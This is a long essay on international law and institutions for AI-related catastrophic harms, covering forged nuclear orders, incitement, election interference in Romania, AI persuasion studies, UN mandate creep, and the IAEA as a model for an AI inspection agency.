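Suppose two nuclear-armed states have put their forces on alert. Someone uses AI to imitate a general's voice and tells a missile crew to prepare to fire, or sends the public a false warning of incoming missiles. Millions of people could die, many of them in countries that had no part in the dispute. A judge would only have to establish who sent the message and whether the general authorized it, not which government is in the right.

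In a milder case in December 2016, a website invented an Israeli threat to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was fictitious, and the matter ended there. The two governments were not in a crisis and had time to correct the mistake.

A ban would need careful wording, because the laws of war let armies deceive each other. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions lists misinformation among the permitted ruses, so a forged order that sends an enemy's tanks down the wrong road may be lawful. Governments would more readily accept a ban that covered only forged nuclear orders and warnings. Some made a wider promise in a 1936 League of Nations convention, agreeing to stop broadcasts that would harm international understanding through statements the broadcasters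 knew, or ought to have known, were incorrect.

A court would be far too slow to help during the crisis. Direct lines between governments would help more. Guterres recommended them to the Security Council in November 2026 to prevent misunderstandings and escalation, Yeni Şafak reports. He also said that humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua.

### Incitement to mass killing

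Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart ideas of all kinds, "regardless of frontiers". A state may restrict that freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, health or morals. Article 20 requires states to prohibit propaganda for war, and any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence.

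Neither article bans lies as such. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Committee said the covenant does not permit a general ban on expressing mistaken opinions or wrong interpretations of past events. Some democracies consider even Article 20 too broad, and the United States ratified the covenant on condition that the article would not require it to restrict free speech.

Incitement to genocide is a much narrower offence, and the Security Council has already helped to punish it. In 1994 it used Chapter VII to create a tribunal for Rwanda, where extremists had killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. In the Media case, the tribunal convicted two founders of the radio station RTLM and the editor of the newspaper *Kangura* in 2003 of genocide, direct and public incitement to commit genocide, and other crimes.

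The appeals judges narrowed those convictions in 2007. They held that RTLM's broadcasts before 6 April 1994 had stirred up ethnic hatred, but that prosecutors had not proved that the broadcasts directly called for genocide. The station did call for genocide after that date, when the mass killing began. The judges cut the sentence of one founder, Ferdinand Nahimana, from life to 30 years. RTLM called Tutsi cockroaches and described killing as work, so the judges had to interpret coded language, but what listeners understood by those words is a question of fact.

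The judges still disagreed about speech that fell short of incitement. The majority accepted that hate speech could form part of the crime of persecution when it accompanied mass violence. Theodor Meron, dissenting in part, thought hate speech alone should never support a conviction.

Incitement against people in one country often causes harm beyond its borders. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled from Myanmar to Bangladesh in 2017 after a campaign of hatred, and UN investigators found that Facebook had been a useful tool for spreading it. A minimal world organization would be justified in acting even without a refugee crisis, because mass killing inside a single state falls under the human rights half of its task.

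A militia leader who uses AI to produce thousands of calls to murder in local languages is as guilty as one who reads them out on the radio. If a chatbot produced such calls without anyone intending it, a court might be unable to convict anyone of incitement, because the crime requires intent. The organization could still order a government to take the system offline.

### Lies that endanger peacekeepers

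On 19 December 2023 the United Arab Emirates and Albania convened an informal Security Council meeting on AI, hate speech and disinformation. They used the Arria formula, in which members hear from outsiders without taking decisions. In their concept note, which Security Council Report published, they asked how the Council should assess AI's power to disrupt and how to counter incitement and disinformation in line with international law.

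Melissa Fleming, the UN's head of communications, told the meeting that AI could produce large volumes of convincing falsehoods cheaply and with little trace. According to the United Nations, she cited a survey in which over 70 per cent of responding peacekeepers said that false information severely hampered their work. The survey does not show how much of that false information came from AI. She also reported that the number of AI-generated news sites with little or no human oversight had risen from 49 to nearly 600 since May.

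According to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on "Artificial Intelligence"* (2023), a preview of the meeting, some Council members were likely to say that disinformation had increased the risks to UN staff in Mali and the Central African Republic. If a crowd burned a peacekeeping base after seeing a fabricated video of peacekeepers handing rifles to rebels, the victims would include soldiers from several countries and the civilians they were protecting. A judge could decide whether the video was genuine and whether its maker wanted people to attack the base.

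The same judge should have no authority over a speaker who calls the peacekeepers useless or says they serve foreign interests. Some factual accusations that look like hostile rumours also turn out to be true. After cholera broke out in Haiti in 2010, Haitians blamed a camp of UN peacekeepers from Nepal. The UN resisted the accusation for years while the disease killed nearly 10,000 people, and Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon did not apologize until 2016. If the UN had been able to suppress dangerous falsehoods about its missions, its officials might have suppressed the accusation about cholera.

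The hosts of the 2023 meeting welcomed automated tools that find hate speech and disinformation, but warned that the tools might suppress legitimate speech and intrude on privacy (Permanent Mission of Albania to the UN, 2023).

Guterres was also cautious in November 2026, when he proposed remedies that do not require the Council to rule on what is true. He told the Council that a fabricated voice or video could derail a peace process or incite violence, and that such attacks often aim to silence women in politics and peacemaking, according to Yeni Şafak. He wanted technology companies to detect campaigns that spread falsehoods and incite violence, Xinhua reports, and he wanted people to rebuild trust by meeting in person.

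### Covert interference in an election

A foreign government that secretly campaigns for one candidate wrongs the voters, who think they are hearing from fellow citizens. The campaign crosses a border, but the harm is usually confined to the country holding the election. International law forbids states to intervene in each other's affairs, so this looks like a matter for a court.

The International Court of Justice said in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that an unlawful intervention must use coercion and must concern something a state is entitled to decide freely, such as its choice of political system. A government that hacks into another country's vote count and changes the totals meets both conditions, because it takes the decision away from the voters. Paying for thousands of fake accounts is much less clearly coercive, since the voters still choose for themselves, though on bad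 information. Some lawyers prefer to call such a campaign a violation of a people's right to self-determination, but a judge would still need to decide how much foreign influence is too much.

Romania's 2024 presidential election shows how hard it can be to establish the facts. Călin Georgescu, a far-right, pro-Russian candidate, had 1 per cent in one poll three weeks before the first round on 24 November, which he won with 22.9 per cent. Observator News' *A reuşit "Regele TikTokului" din România să influenţeze alegerile prezidenţiale din 2024?*, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, describes tens of thousands of fake TikTok accounts promoting him. One hashtag with his name drew 73.2 million views in seven days, in a country with about 9 million TikTok users.

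The Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result on 2 December. Two days later the authorities released intelligence documents about the campaign, and on 6 December the court annulled the whole election. Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*, summarizes the court's reasons: undeclared funding (Georgescu had declared zero campaign spending), political advertising without the required labels, and the opaque use of digital technology and AI.

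According to the Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), Romania's Constitutional Court did not explicitly mention foreign influence when it annulled the 2024 presidential election, although it referred to the country's sovereignty and relied on intelligence documents. Many people nevertheless remember the election as annulled because of Russia. The commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, considers annulment justified only in very exceptional circumstances. It also advised courts not to base such a decision solely on classified information, according to Radio Romania International's *The Venice Commission and the Romanian elections* (2025).

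Evidence of a Russian role came later and remains in dispute. In May 2025, Šlerka wrote in *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook* that nobody had yet proved it. That September, Romania's prosecutor general, Alex Florența, said that Russia had orchestrated a large-scale hybrid campaign (a mix of cyberattacks, disinformation and other covert pressure). He also said that AI had generated much of the online promotion, according to Romania Insider's *Former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu sent to trial for complicity*.

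The Irish Times' *Romanian prosecutors charge pro-Russian former presidential candidate* (2025) reports that prosecutors charged Georgescu and 21 others over an alleged plan to stir up unrest after the annulment, and that he denies wrongdoing. La Verità's *Romania, si sgretolano le accuse dietro l'annullamento delle elezioni*, an article hostile to the annulment, reports that an appeal court in Bucharest later found that investigators had obtained much of the evidence against him illegally. That finding does not settle whether Russia interfered.

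Nicușor Dan, who won the 2025 rerun of Romania's presidential election, said in November 2026 that Russian influence was not the reason for the annulment. He cited the funding, the unlabelled advertising and the abuse of social media, including 27,000 coordinated accounts that TikTok had identified, according to Fakti.bg's *Romania's presidential election was not annulled because of Russian influence*. ADZ's *Basis der Wahlannullierung vor Journalisten erklärt* puts the number at 26,000 and adds that he clarified the same day that Russia had tried to manipulate the vote. His promised official report on the interference had still not appeared.

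European institutions have not settled the matter either. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's complaint because the right he relied on covers elections to a legislature, and Romania's presidency is not part of one. According to its *Q&A* (2025), the court judged neither the fairness of the election nor the annulment. The European Commission opened an investigation of TikTok in December 2024 and was still pursuing it in October 2026, as Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România* reports.

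None of these accounts shows how many votes the campaign changed. Septimius Parvu of the Romanian think tank Expert Forum says that election-day fraud does not explain the result, and that many people were voting against the governing parties. According to Swissinfo's *What Romania's election turmoil reveals about TikTok's political influence*, which reports his views, the TikTok campaign probably cost millions of euros. Parvu calls the annulment a "nuclear decision" that caused a new crisis of trust.

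The Romanian judges could rule on more than Georgescu's opinions, because whether an advertisement carries a label is a question of fact. But they were applying Romanian law, which forbids third parties to campaign, whereas American law protects unlimited independent spending on elections. A world court would have to make a political choice between such systems before it could call a campaign unfair. It would also face many cases. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 national elections between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) intervened, with the United States responsible for 81 of the interventions.

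### Lawful persuasion by AI

Political parties can also use AI openly, and experiments published in 2025 suggest that it persuades people well. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which a model argued for it.

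Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasive effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructing it to use particular methods raised it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect. A model set up to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by about 16 points on average. The most effective methods filled conversations with factual claims, and the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

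In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, two months before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies found for video advertisements. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

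These numbers probably overstate what a campaign could achieve, because the researchers recruited people to hold the conversations. Most voters will not spend several minutes arguing with a party's chatbot, and they also hear from the other side. But the experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and a small effect can decide a close election.

When the messages are lawful, it is hard to say who is harmed. A voter who changes her mind after learning an accurate fact about a candidate's tax plan has lost nothing. If she was told something false, she has a grievance, but politicians made misleading claims about taxes long before AI. A judge deciding when persuasion becomes manipulation would need a theory of how citizens ought to form their opinions. National parliaments can require disclosure of who is behind a chatbot, and voters can replace the legislators if they dislike the rule.

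### The argument over "information security"

Russia, China and several Central Asian states have long wanted international rules that cover more than incitement. In 2009 the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional body led by Russia and China, signed an agreement on international information security. Its list of threats includes information harmful to other states' political and social systems and their "spiritual, moral and cultural environment".

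China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan took the idea to the General Assembly in 2011 with a proposed code of conduct. Its signatories would help one another curb information that incites terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability. A 2015 revision, which Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan also sponsored, dropped some of that wording but still asked states not to use information technology to undermine one another's stability.

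These governments can make a serious case, because foreign propaganda has helped bring down governments. A state that cannot influence what its citizens read on American platforms may feel as exposed as one that cannot guard its coast. Western governments share some of this fear, as the European Union showed when it banned the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

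The free-expression objection is that stability is the wrong thing to protect. An exiled newspaper that proves a president stole public money undermines political stability, and so does a foreign broadcaster that reports a massacre. Under the 2011 code, the governments they expose could ask other states to help silence them. Article 19 of the covenant protects information that crosses borders partly because people under censorship often have no other source.

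Governments in other regions disagree along similar lines. At the General Assembly in 2023, Bahrain spoke of preventing the misuse of freedoms in matters such as religious contempt, while Iceland wanted to separate individual expression from state propaganda and artificially generated misinformation, according to Digital Watch's *Content governance at UNGA78*. In April 2025, a participant in an informal Council meeting on AI opposed using the technology to interfere in other states' "internal affairs, social systems, or social order", according to Security Council Report. Almost any political criticism from abroad could count as interference in "social order". Brazil had warned the Council in July 2023 not to "overly securitize" AI, which is the danger that securitization theory describes.

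### Where the line falls

The world organization could act on content without judging politics if it limited itself to content likely to cause mass killing or war soon. A court would also have to be able to identify the wrong from the content's origin, its authenticity or its call for violence. Whether the content was unfair, offensive or destabilizing would not matter.

A forged nuclear order and direct incitement to genocide both satisfy this rule. A fabricated recording of a rebel leader rejecting a ceasefire would too, if it was about to cause fighting to resume. Attacks on peacekeepers usually kill far fewer people, but the Council sent the peacekeepers and has a duty to protect them. It could therefore require states to act against anyone who calls for such attacks or fabricates evidence to provoke them, while leaving all other criticism of its missions alone.

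Election interference would stay outside the mandate, even when it is unlawful. National courts can enforce campaign law, and a wronged state can impose sanctions or take a case to the International Court of Justice if both sides accept the court's jurisdiction. Romania reran its annulled 2024 presidential election within six months, so the harm was serious but not irreversible in the way an AI catastrophe could be. Giving a world body the power to declare a winner illegitimate would also give it a say in who governs every country.

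The hardest exception is a candidate who wins with covert foreign help and then abolishes elections, persecutes a minority or invades a neighbour. The organization could respond to the persecution or the invasion without first deciding why people had voted for the candidate. If the winner only abolished elections, it could do nothing, and the citizens would suffer a real loss. Rawls left the right to vote off his short list of human rights for a similar reason, since peoples who reject aggression and genocide still disagree about how to choose their rulers.

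## Whether limited security mandates stay limited

A rule that keeps election interference out of a security mandate is useful only if later officials and governments obey it. Habermas would give the world organization no authority to expand its own powers, but several security bodies have expanded beyond their original tasks without any amendment to their founding treaties, which critics call mandate creep.

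A body can go beyond its original mandate by taking up new subjects, acquiring new powers or using its existing powers on new targets. Suppose governments founded a body to inspect the largest AI laboratories, to prevent anyone from using their models to design a pathogen. It would have a new subject if it began to judge chatbots' answers about politics, a new power if it could close laboratories as well as inspect them, and new targets if it also inspected universities. Some of this growth might be sensible, but the founding governments would not have agreed to it.

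### Why mandates grow

One explanation is that international officials become independent of the governments that employ them. Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), draw on the sociologist Max Weber, who traced the power of bureaucrats to rules and expertise. People accept an official's decision because it follows from impersonal rules, and governments find it hard to overrule staff who know the subject better than they do. Seeming neutral and technical gives officials more power, because they don't appear to be exercising it.

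That power includes deciding what words mean. The UN refugee agency's definition of a refugee, for example, affects the lives of thousands of people. Barnett and Finnemore point out that officials promoted a wider meaning of security after the Cold War, which justified more intervention inside states, especially poor ones. Sinclair (2015) raises the possibility that such attempts at reform are hard to distinguish from the "civilizing mission" that colonial powers used to excuse violence. The staff of an AI body would have similar power if they decided which models counted as dangerous.

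Powerful states have their own reasons to stretch a mandate. A government that wants to act abroad may find it easier to reinterpret an existing mandate than to win a vote on a new one. Seabrooke and Sending describe a school of thought in which international organizations are tools of a dominant state and can take the initiative only while they please that state.

Liu (2026), in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, combines the two explanations. Liu collected 630,500 job advertisements from 234 organizations, published between 2007 and 2024, to find out what their staff worked on. Officials often took up new subjects without instructions, but their organizations expanded into climate change or AI only when their most important state backer prioritized the subject. They cut back that work when the backer lost interest, as US-dominated organizations did on climate after Donald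 Trump won the 2016 election.

The pattern comes from job advertisements, which describe what staff do rather than what an organization may lawfully order, so it may not hold for a body with binding powers. If it does, an AI mandate could shrink as well as grow, depending on what the United States or China wanted at the time.

### A sanctions list that outgrew the Taliban

The Security Council's best-known list of terrorists began as a way to pressure one regime, the Taliban, which then ruled most of Afghanistan. In resolution 1267 of 15 October 1999, the Council ordered states to freeze the Taliban's funds and ban its flights until the regime handed over Osama bin Laden.

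In December 2000 the Council extended the freeze to bin Laden and his associates for twelve months. In January 2002, after the September 11 attacks, it dropped the sanctions' link to Afghanistan and replaced the expiry date with a review, after which the sanctions would continue unless the Council changed them.

A committee of the Council's fifteen members could now list people anywhere in the world. Governments proposed names, often based on secret intelligence, and in the early years a name went on the list if no member objected within 48 hours. Listed people lost access to their money and could not travel abroad, but they had no hearing. In 2011 the Council moved the Taliban to a separate list, so the original list no longer covers the group it was meant for. In 2015 the Council added Islamic State to the original list.

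The committee was still revising the list in August 2026, as the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 21 Entries* (2026) shows. By then, a team of experts that monitors the sanctions had produced its 37th report, which came with the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026).

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman who denied supporting terrorism, went on the list in October 2001. The European Union froze his assets, as the Council required, and he sued. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that the EU had violated his rights to a hearing, to effective judicial review and to property. The judges claimed no authority over the Security Council and annulled only the EU regulation as it applied to him. But European governments might now be unable to obey the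 Council without breaking European law.

Partly to avoid that conflict, the Council created an Ombudsperson in December 2009 to review requests for removal from the list. At first the Ombudsperson could only report to the committee. Since June 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, eleven years after listing him, and he won his final case against the EU the following year.

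By 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases through this process and granted 71 of the requests, according to UN Security Council (2024). The high success rate suggests that many listings were weak or out of date, although people with good cases are also more likely to apply. The Ombudsperson has no authority over the Council's other sanctions lists.

### General duties without a definition of terrorism

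Seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1373. It required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, refuse them shelter and help other states prosecute them. The Council did not define terrorism, because governments had argued for decades about whether the word covered armed resistance to foreign occupation. In 2004 it described the kinds of acts it meant but did not require states to adopt that description.

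Governments therefore used their own definitions. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, counted more than 140 countries that had passed or revised counter-terrorism laws by 2012. In 2014, Saudi Arabia's interior ministry listed calls for atheism as terrorist acts.

India's main counter-terrorism law cites resolution 1373 in its preamble. In 2020 the authorities used it to arrest Stan Swamy, an 83-year-old Jesuit priest who had defended tribal people's land rights, on suspicion of links to Maoist rebels. He denied the charge and died in custody nine months later. Resolution 1373 allowed governments to present broad laws as an international duty, although they do not need a UN resolution to arrest their critics.

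The Council also added new subjects. In 2014 it required states to prosecute people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups, and in 2017 it required states to collect airline passenger records and biometric data such as fingerprints. According to Global Issues, briefers planned to discuss militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms for the September 2026 anniversary of the attacks, and members had reportedly held tense talks over new wording about technology.

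AI could easily enter the Council's binding work in this way. The Center on International Cooperation advises repurposing the Council's existing tools, which is practical but also lets a mandate grow without a vote on whether it should.

### Libya and the change of aim

On 17 March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1973 by ten votes to none. Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. The resolution authorized willing states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but ruled out a foreign occupation force. It did not mention removing Gaddafi.

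A month later the American, British and French leaders wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. France dropped weapons to the rebels, and NATO kept bombing until October, when rebels killed Gaddafi after NATO aircraft struck his convoy. The Council did not vote again on the purpose of the campaign before he died.

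In 2016 the foreign affairs committee of Britain's own House of Commons concluded that an intervention to protect Libyan civilians had "drifted into an opportunist policy of regime change". Defenders of the campaign could say that those civilians would never be safe while Gaddafi ruled. The theory that independent bureaucrats stretch mandates does not explain this case, because governments stretched this one themselves and no UN official commanded the aircraft.

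On 4 October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution condemning the violence in Syria, although it imposed no sanctions. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said the Council could not consider Syria separately from events in Libya. South Africa, which had voted for resolution 1973, abstained and complained that states had gone far beyond earlier mandates.

Russia had an ally and a naval base to protect in Syria, so it might have used its veto even without the Libyan campaign. South Africa had no comparable interest, so its change of vote is better evidence that the campaign reduced trust in the Council.

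An AI mandate could go wrong in the same way. If the Council authorized "all necessary measures" to stop a dangerous training run, a hostile neighbour might bomb power stations as well as the data centre, and then decide that the danger would remain as long as the government stayed in power.

### The vote on blame for chemical attacks

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the 1993 convention banning chemical weapons. Until 2018 it could say whether such weapons had been used but not who had used them, according to UN News (2018). A separate team, set up by the Security Council in 2015, identified attackers in Syria. It found the Syrian government responsible for several attacks, including one with the nerve agent sarin in April 2017. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate later that year.

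Eleven governments then called a special session of the convention's members. On 27 June 2018 the members voted by 82 to 24 to let OPCW staff identify attackers in Syria, as OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records. India and South Africa voted against the decision, as did Russia, China, Iran and Syria. The 82 members that voted for the new power were fewer than half of the convention's 193 parties, and McLeish, in *Chemical weapons*, counts 26 abstentions. The text, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), also extends the power beyond Syria by allowing staff to help any member identify attackers on its territory if that member asks.

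Russia's delegate argued that only an amendment to the convention could give the organization the power to assign blame, and that this power belongs to the Security Council because assigning blame is part of coercing states (Kalamanov (2018), in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*). Supporters relied on an article that requires the members' conference to promote the convention's object and purpose.

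Russia's method would have let Syria, the accused government, prevent the investigation, because a single negative vote can block an amendment. But under the opposing argument, a majority could justify almost any new power by saying that it promotes the treaty's purpose.

The opponents then contested the budget. According to McLeish, in October 2018 the OPCW's executive council failed to approve money for the work. The full membership approved it in November by 99 votes to 27 and rejected a Chinese and Russian proposal for a working group to review how the OPCW would carry out the June decision.

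The new power has remained modest. In its fifth report, the OPCW (2026) investigation team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people it could name. But the team cannot convict anyone, compel witnesses to give evidence, or make a final finding that a state has broken the convention. Syria cooperated only after its government fell in December 2024. The new power was mandate creep in the sense that many members had not agreed to it, but it served the organization's original purpose much more closely than the Libyan campaign served resolution 1973.

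### A committee that stayed narrow

The mandate of the committee that monitors Security Council resolution 1540, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, has hardly grown. It still covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them. The Council first set up the committee for two years and has renewed it several times, most recently in November 2022 for ten years. The committee collects national reports, matches countries that need help with those that offer it, and works by consensus. It does not investigate violations or punish anyone.

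A clear definition probably helped keep the committee's subject narrow. The committee under resolution 1373 also cannot punish, yet its work has spread from terrorist finance to fingerprints and now to AI. Governments can stretch the term "terrorist", even to cover a priest, far more easily than the term "chemical weapon". But the OPCW has an equally clear subject and still acquired a major power, so a clear definition does not seem to stop a body from gaining powers.

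The 1540 committee's weakness is the more likely reason it has gained no new powers. When Council members wanted to punish North Korea and Iran over their nuclear programmes, they created separate sanctions committees, so powerful states had little reason to strengthen this one. A state that neglects its duties under resolution 1540 therefore has little to fear from the committee. An equally weak AI body might never abuse its mandate, but it could do little about a government that sheltered a dangerous laboratory.

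### Designing limits for AI

A binding resolution on AI catastrophe would need real powers and limits on them. Resolution 1373 shows the risk of vague terms, so drafters might prefer a closed definition, which lists exactly what the body may regulate. But such a definition can become outdated, as shown by the lists of chemicals that the OPCW uses for declarations and inspections.

Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, reports that these lists did not change between April 1997 and June 2020, despite published claims that Soviet scientists had worked on novichoks, a more toxic family of nerve agents. Governments acted only after Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Russia opposed adding novichoks until other states accepted its own proposal for further additions (Arms Control Association,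 *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*). The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019).

If a new generation of AI models appeared every four months, six would arrive during a delay of that length. A list could also describe the wrong thing. A rule that required testing each AI system on its own might have missed the danger in the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which involved many agents in contact with one another. A limit on the computing power used in training would be precise, but developers keep finding ways to produce the same abilities with less.

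Under what Kelle calls the general-purpose criterion, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone means to use as a weapon, even if it is not on the convention's lists. Using a novichok in Salisbury was therefore illegal before novichoks were listed. An AI mandate could similarly combine a permanent definition of the harm, based on magnitude and irreversibility, with a technical list of abilities that trigger inspection. Because nobody intends loss of control, the definition would have to depend, rather than on intent, on whether operators can stop the system.

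Experts could update the technical list every few months, but Barnett and Finnemore would expect this to give the experts more power. Governments could limit that power by requiring the experts to explain how each new entry could lead to the harm in the permanent definition, and by letting an independent reviewer remove entries that could not lead to it.

Expiry dates would force governments to reconsider the list and any orders based on it. A six-month expiry would suit the list, given the pace of AI, but the basic duty to prevent anyone from running an uncontrollable system should last much longer. Otherwise a developer could wait for the duty to lapse when governments disagreed about renewing it. Expiry can also shift a power to another body, as when the OPCW began to identify attackers because the Council's own team had lost its mandate.

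Independent review would have to be much faster than it was for Kadi. If a world body wrongly banned a company's model for a year, competitors would probably overtake the company in that time. A reviewer would need to decide within weeks, employ technical experts, and see evidence that intelligence agencies or companies wanted to keep secret. But an order should usually stay in force during the review, because a mistaken release could be irreversible. The reviewer should also be able to overturn orders, which the Ombudsperson could not do at first.

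If the world organization placed duties on states, as resolution 1540 does, it would not need to keep its own blacklist of companies and researchers, and national courts could hear appeals. Those appeals would protect people only where courts are independent. A government could use a duty to control dangerous AI as an excuse to ban a model that produces criticism of its leaders, much as others used resolution 1373 against dissidents. An AI resolution should therefore state that it gives no authority to restrict political content. Because laws take time to pass, governments would also have to let regulators adopt changes to the technical list without waiting for parliament.

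The hardest limit to design is renewed consent, a requirement that governments vote before a body gains any new subject, power or class of targets. If every newly discovered AI ability needed such a vote, the mandate would always be out of date. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial solution, because its members can change its lists of chemicals by a simpler procedure than the one for amending the treaty. An AI body could likewise add abilities to its list without a new vote by governments, provided they fit the permanent definition of harm. It would still need governments' consent to gain the power to close laboratories or to regulate anything outside that definition.

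Even a six-month cycle might be too slow for a danger that appeared suddenly. Governments could let the body act for 30 days against a system that met the permanent definition but was not yet on the list. They would have to require a vote for each renewal, because otherwise the body could make this emergency power permanent by repeatedly renewing its own orders.

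## Whether a technical agency like the IAEA could stay neutral on AI

Governments that don't trust a world body to make political decisions about AI could give it only technical work. Its inspectors would measure and report, and governments would decide how to respond. People who suggest this usually have in mind the IAEA, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

Such an agency could be neutral in three ways:

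- **Measurement** is neutral if inspectors would get the same result whoever owned the thing they were measuring.
- **Selection** is neutral if the rules on whom and what to inspect favour nobody.
- **Consequences** are neutral if the same violation brings the same response, whichever state commits it.

A police force with perfectly calibrated speed cameras could measure speed neutrally and still be biased in whom it monitored and punished, if it installed the cameras only in poor districts and cancelled the mayor's fines.

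### How the IAEA works

The Statute of the IAEA, in force since July 1957, gives every member a vote in an annual General Conference and leaves most decisions to a 35-member Board of Governors. The outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member from each region not represented among those ten. The General Conference elects the other 22. The Board decides most questions by simple majority, and no member has a veto. The agency's staff may not take instructions from any government.

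The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Each state declares this material, and inspectors compare its records with their own measurements, seal containers, install cameras and take samples that might reveal undeclared work.

IAEA inspectors look above all for the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which the agency's 2022 safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency also estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days and spent reactor fuel in one to three months, so inspectors need to check the metal more often.

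Before 1991, inspectors under this system missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq because they concentrated on the material that Iraq had declared. In May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in response to such failures. States that accept such a protocol give the agency more information and let inspectors visit more places, including some where the state has declared no nuclear material.

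Inspectors who find a violation report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. Under the Statute, the Board tells the state to correct the violation and reports the violation to all members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. The agency can withdraw its technical help or suspend a member's privileges, but it must leave sanctions and force to the Security Council.

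### Accurate measurement under pressure

The IAEA's work in Iraq in 2002 and 2003 is the best evidence that its measurements can be neutral. Its inspectors returned in November 2002, when the United States, the agency's largest funder, was claiming that Saddam Hussein had restarted his nuclear weapons programme. On 7 March 2003 Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of this, and that documents describing a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were not authentic. The United States invaded Iraq two weeks later. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its programme in 1991.

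ElBaradei's staff got the right answer even though a very powerful government wanted a different one. It helped that the question was about physical things. A working enrichment plant needs buildings, electricity and thousands of machines, and it leaves uranium particles that a laboratory can identify.

Experts dispute the thresholds that inspectors use. The IAEA's threshold for plutonium is 8 kg, while the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg, according to Moore (2025), *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. Moore estimates that halving the IAEA's figure would require about twice as many inspections, which makes any change politically difficult for an agency short of money. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wanted to cut the thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their current levels, according to a paper published by the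 Nonproliferation Policy Education Center.

The 8 kg figure therefore reflects a judgement about cost as well as physics. But it is the same for Japan as for Iran, so it favours neither. An AI agency could also set a debatable limit and apply it impartially.

### Unequal rules and political seats

The NPT treats states unequally. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested nuclear weapons before 1967, keep those weapons, and it does not require them to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Each of the five gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, and inspectors choose which ones to visit. However accurate the inspectors' measurements are, they do not cover the five states' warheads.

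Defenders of the NPT can reply that its purpose was to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and that the nuclear powers would not have joined on equal terms. The same bargain would work badly for AI, because the most capable and potentially most dangerous models come from the United States and China, two of the leading powers. If those two countries let inspectors see only the laboratories they had listed, the agency would spend much of its time in countries that posed little danger.

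Governments also fought over who would run the IAEA. During negotiations in 1956, India's delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create a "colonial situation" (Mayhew 2026, *A Long and Tiresome Journey*). Egypt wanted any country that claimed superiority in atomic energy to prove it. Belgium, then a major uranium producer, argued that producers had a right to Board seats because the agency could not exist without them. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, could make a similar claim in an AI agency, but it is not a member of the United Nations.

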